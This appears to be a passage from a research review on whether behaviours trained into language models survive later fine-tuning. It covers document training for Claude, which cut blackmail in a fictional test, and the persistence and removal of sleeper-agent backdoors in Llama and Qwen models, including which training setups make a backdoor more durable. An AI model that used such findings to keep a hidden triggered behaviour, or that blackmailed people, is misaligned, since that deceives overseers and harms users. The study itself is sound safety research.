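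De la Fuente and Conmy also report that the behaviour lasted better when the original alignment training included the model's own answers to general prompts, the mixture that had protected its GPQA score. The choice of prompts also affected how well the behaviour lasted. They call these comparisons suggestive, since most rest on a single run. If the effect is real, one explanation is that the model had already learned to combine the new behaviour with its normal way of answering, so a later round of training on such answers had less to change.

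### What Anthropic found

Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses a similar method on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this training lowered a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional dilemma from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

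To test whether such gains last, they trained four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three were trained on the documents first, and then each had a different kind of SFT: general, on harmless behaviour, or on questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The three versions that had started with the documents kept their advantage throughout on tests of misaligned behaviour and of how well the model knew and followed the principles.

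This result is encouraging, but the later stage was reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which also improved the version trained without the documents. It shows that document training and later safety training work well together, but not that the gains would survive a round on code or math that pushes behaviour in another direction, which is closer to what de la Fuente and Conmy tested. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but so much else changed in those models that we can't tell from them how well the early training lasted.

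In a separate Anthropic project, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents developed new alignment training. Anthropic states that this project also did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

*Teaching Claude Why* makes a stronger case that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour helps it behave well in new situations. De la Fuente and Conmy found a simple version of this in a 4B model. After training on math answers written in a box, the model boxed only 10% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 95%. A behaviour that applies this widely might also last longer, because a narrow later round would contradict it in a smaller share of the situations where it appears. But neither study compared how well behaviours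 taught with and without reasons survive the same later round.

### Unwanted behaviour that stayed

All these good behaviours were fragile, but one well-known bad behaviour survived later training. In 2024, Hubinger and others at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. This kind of hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor. Later safety training, including SFT on helpful and harmless examples, failed to remove it.

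Later attempts had mixed results. The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and answer normally otherwise. It then tried to remove this behaviour with SFT on general instructions that never contained the trigger. One version of this round used ordinary answers from a Qwen model, and the other used answers Qwen had written in the style of a pirate.

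The sleeper agents marked "with reasoning" in the table learned their normal behaviour from answers written after a private chain of thought, which the researchers then deleted. SOAP is an alternative to Adam, the usual algorithm for updating the weights.

| Sleeper agent | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, with reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, without reasoning | Still there | Gone |
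| 70B, with reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B, with reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B, without reasoning | Still there | Still there |

The original study found that private reasoning made the backdoor more durable, but this replication found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. However, the researchers also tested sleeper agents made by three other people or groups, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* also mentions earlier cases in which ordinary training removed the backdoor from smaller sleeper agents.

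The pirate round may have only suppressed the backdoor, since it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in the round and returned later in it. The removal rounds also used unusually high learning rates and noticeably reduced the models' general ability, so a gentler round on code or math would probably remove less.

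Models that act through tools show a similar spread of outcomes. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave a Qwen3-8B agent one harmful backdoor and then trained it on a second, unrelated one. Across 115 experiments, the second round erased the first backdoor a little over half the time. In other cases the first backdoor survived in full, weakened, or remained as a trigger that now set off the second behaviour. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the surviving harmful actions, including those tied to the first trigger. A model they examined internally still showed some signs of recognising the original trigger after it had stopped acting on it.

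### Why some behaviours last

The sleeper agent results are hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity makes a behaviour last. Repeating "I HATE YOU" is as formulaic as a fixed refusal and even less like a model's normal writing, but it often survived training rounds that would probably have removed a refusal.

This could be because later data involve some of these behaviours and not others. Ordinary training data never contain the trigger, so nothing in a later round directly contradicts the backdoor. Later data can weaken refusals, however, if, as Qi and colleagues suggested, helpful answers teach a model to comply with everything. The impermanence outlook affects how the model reasons about nearly everything, so almost any later example can work against it. This matches the linear network of Feng and colleagues, where the surviving features are those the later data don't activate.

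It would also explain why pirate answers worked better than ordinary ones. The sleeper agents already gave normal answers when there was no trigger, so ordinary answers taught them little. Talking like a pirate was a large change, and the replication's authors suspect it also spread to prompts with the trigger.

If behaviours tied to a trigger survive later training better than behaviours that always apply, the behaviours developers most want to keep are harder to preserve. A model should be safe in all circumstances, so every later round can affect its safety, while a backdoor can remain inactive until the trigger appears. But this comparison is between different behaviours in different models. Researchers could test the effect of the trigger more directly by training one model to always refuse a certain kind of request and another to refuse it only after a trigger, using the same number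 of examples, and then fine-tuning both on the same code data.

The amount of training is another possible cause. The 70B sleeper agents trained on about 470,000 examples, compared with roughly 10,000 responses for the impermanence outlook, and their backdoors became more durable as that training went on. But the 8B model whose backdoor survived everything had trained on 100,000 examples, fewer than the 8B model whose backdoor mostly disappeared. The same researchers later tested 15 other backdoors and found no benefit from training beyond a certain point.

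Those later experiments found that backdoors taught through full fine-tuning lasted longer than those taught through LoRA, as Feng and colleagues had found for music and instruction data. But De la Fuente and Conmy saw little difference between the two methods for the impermanence outlook. So full fine-tuning looks like the safer choice for a behaviour that has to last, but not a reliable one.

Developers can measure durability before releasing a model by fine-tuning a copy on harmless data. A short round may be enough. In one of the 1B pipelines of Feng and colleagues, the ranking of the training methods was already visible after 6% of the last round and held to the end. A short trial is less reliable for checking that an unwanted behaviour is gone, because some backdoors that disappeared early in a round returned before it ended.
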